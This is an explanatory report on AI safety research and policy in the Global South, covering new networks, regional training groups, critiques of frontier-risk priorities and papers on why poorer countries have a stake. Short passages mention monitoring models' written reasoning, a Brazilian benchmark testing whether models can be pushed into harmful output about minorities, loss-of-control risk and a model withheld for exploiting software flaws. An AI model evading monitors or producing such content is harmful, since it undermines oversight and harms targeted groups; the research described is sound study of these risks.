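On 20 February 2026, research groups from several continents launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at India's AI Impact Summit. The founders are Digital Futures Lab and a centre at the technical university IIT Madras, both in India, together with ITS Rio, the Global Center on AI Governance and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many poorer countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent groups could find risks that laboratory tests miss. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes five initial projects:

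- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a mistake the language tests might catch. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that relied on the literal translation could miss an emergency.

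These projects mostly concern AI applications, so the network complements the state institutes more than it duplicates their work. It may also struggle to get attention. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, complained of exclusion. He said "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies," so he thought richer countries were excluded too.

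Britain plans a broader agreement through the G20, the group of major economies, which it will chair in 2027. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and the African Union belong to the G20, so the compact could give them a say in frontier safety that they don't have in the testing network. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and the Trump administration opposes strict AI regulation, so the final text may be fairly vague.

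### Groups working on catastrophic risk

A few groups in Latin America train people to work on catastrophic risks from AI. The largest is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members around the city's main public university. It runs courses, workshops where members reproduce recent safety research, and a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have published on how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how to test models for knowledge useful in making weapons. Much of this work comes from weekend events, since no university in the region has a laboratory dedicated to technical AI safety, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*.

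Two of the best-known programmes in Latin America have closed: Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded, and a fellowship at the Mexican university ITAM. Smaller groups continue, including AI Safety Brazil, and *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety Kick-off* announced a regional network to map organisations and support local organisers. The survey estimates that Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has given the region about $800,000 for this work in a few grants. Most of the remaining funding comes from foreign donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

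In Africa, AI Safety South Africa runs courses in Cape Town, and Kenya's ILINA Program trains researchers, some of them at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Several people connected with ILINA have gone on to Cambridge, Oxford or Harvard. The Latin American programmes also tend to send people abroad, which helps their careers but leaves local ministries with few specialists to hire.

These researchers can also carry ideas in the other direction. Sumaya Nur Adan, an ILINA researcher, co-wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) before the network's first meeting. The paper urged members to agree on common practices, especially for the safety frameworks that developers publish.

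### The objection that frontier safety is an imported priority

Critics influenced by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that talk of human extinction takes attention, money and legitimacy away from people AI already harms. In Latin America, public debate about AI is mostly about bias, surveillance, jobs and dependence on foreign companies. When American donors pay for most of the work on catastrophic risk, local institutions have some reason to suspect the work serves someone else's agenda.

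There is little sign of this in official policy so far, since neither the regional roadmaps nor the AI bills contain much on frontier safety. A total of $800,000 over several years is also too little to redirect a region's AI policy. The objection is stronger for specialists. If a regulator has three engineers and assigns two to frontier models, only one is left to examine credit scoring or facial recognition.

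The Globethics position paper suggests that many local advocates want to reorder priorities without excluding frontier risk. Thirty organisations contributed to the paper, and 18 endorsed the final version. They give priority to harms that have already occurred, "without neglecting" those from frontier models and autonomous agents. They ask for regional laboratories whose audits other countries would recognise, and for cooperation with the "International Network of AI Safety Institutes", a name the network had dropped seven months earlier. The contributors aren't a sample of public opinion, but they are the kind of groups the displacement argument is meant to defend.

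Researchers at Brazil's Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, which tests in English and Portuguese whether models can be made to produce harmful content about different minorities. They found that how often a model refuses can vary sharply with the group the request targets. That result could help a Brazilian regulator act against discrimination or a frontier developer repair a safeguard.

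### Abungu's case for a stake and some influence

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced AI would make existing weaknesses worse. It defines "highly capable AI" as systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks. It describes six dangers: economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and a loss of control that could kill many people or even everyone.

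Their economic argument is that AI could reduce export income in the many poorer countries that compete through cheap labour. Companies in rich countries have moved call centres and computer services there to save on wages. If AI does that work for less, the companies may bring it home, and the countries that own the AI would keep most of the gains.

Only the last of the six dangers involves humans losing control of a system, so most of the argument doesn't depend on the scenario that critics find most foreign. But a large stake in these dangers doesn't by itself justify frontier safety rules. Testing a model for dangerous abilities wouldn't help a call-centre worker in Guatemala whose job the model replaces. Such rules are easier to justify for armed conflict, manipulation and loss of control, where a test might reveal the danger before release.

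An earlier paper addresses the reply that these countries can't do anything about it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, identify four possible sources of influence, and assume that catastrophic risk is plausible:

- Developers may train advanced models in supercomputers or data centres in these countries.
- Workers there rate models' answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback.
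- Local developers can modify powerful open models, perhaps making them more dangerous.
- Governments can help design international rules, as they have on climate change and patents for medicines.

Hosting data centres looks like a more important source of leverage than it did in 2023, given the plans for large ones in Patagonia and Brazil. A host government could make safety a condition of its permit, but it would be reluctant to do so while competing with other countries for the investment. US control of advanced chips also reduces the host's leverage. Human raters probably have less influence than they did, because developers increasingly use AI models to judge answers. Open models make domestic rules more relevant, but a government would struggle to find everyone who modifies one.

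International negotiation seems the most promising source for countries with neither data centres nor many raters, but it could also weaken safety rules. Abungu and colleagues consider what would happen if poorer countries decided that they needed highly capable AI to develop, just as many once argued that limits on carbon emissions would hold back growth.

The countries with the most influence may not be those with the most at stake. The 2023 paper's main examples are India and Singapore, but the 2024 paper excludes Singapore from its definition of the Global South. Brazil probably has both a stake and some influence, while Honduras has a stake but would need to act through a coalition.

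### Security as a help to adoption

Another answer to the objection is that safety spending serves local goals directly. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that people and investors adopt a technology when they trust it, and that failures are expensive. In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The attack cost the country about 2.4 percent of a year's economic output.

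Another of their figures is clearly wrong. They say cybercrime cost African countries 10 percent of GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". Africa's combined GDP was well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be about 0.2 percent or less.

Their examples from other technologies are mixed. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated, partly because of safety concerns. That supports dealing with local risks before paying for the technology. Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA grew because people trusted it, but the central bank let it start in 2007 with a letter of no objection, years before parliament passed a law on payment systems. Early supervision may have helped M-PESA more than a detailed statute would have.

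The Costa Rican attack didn't involve advanced AI, and backups and ordinary network security would have done more against it than tests of frontier models. But the two kinds of protection are becoming harder to separate as models get better at finding flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for public release because it could exploit such flaws quickly. Lacombe (2026) reports in *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais* that Danielle Ayres, director of information security in the president's security office, was following such systems closely but didn't consider Brazil especially vulnerable.

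On 17 June 2026, the day Ayres spoke, President Lula told G7 leaders that AI policy should protect children and women online and give more countries a say in governance, according to Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026). The Brazilian government had thus encountered frontier risk through its cybersecurity staff, while the president's public agenda focused on platforms and rights. Officials who protect government networks may be the first in the region to have a practical use for a foreign safety institute's test results.
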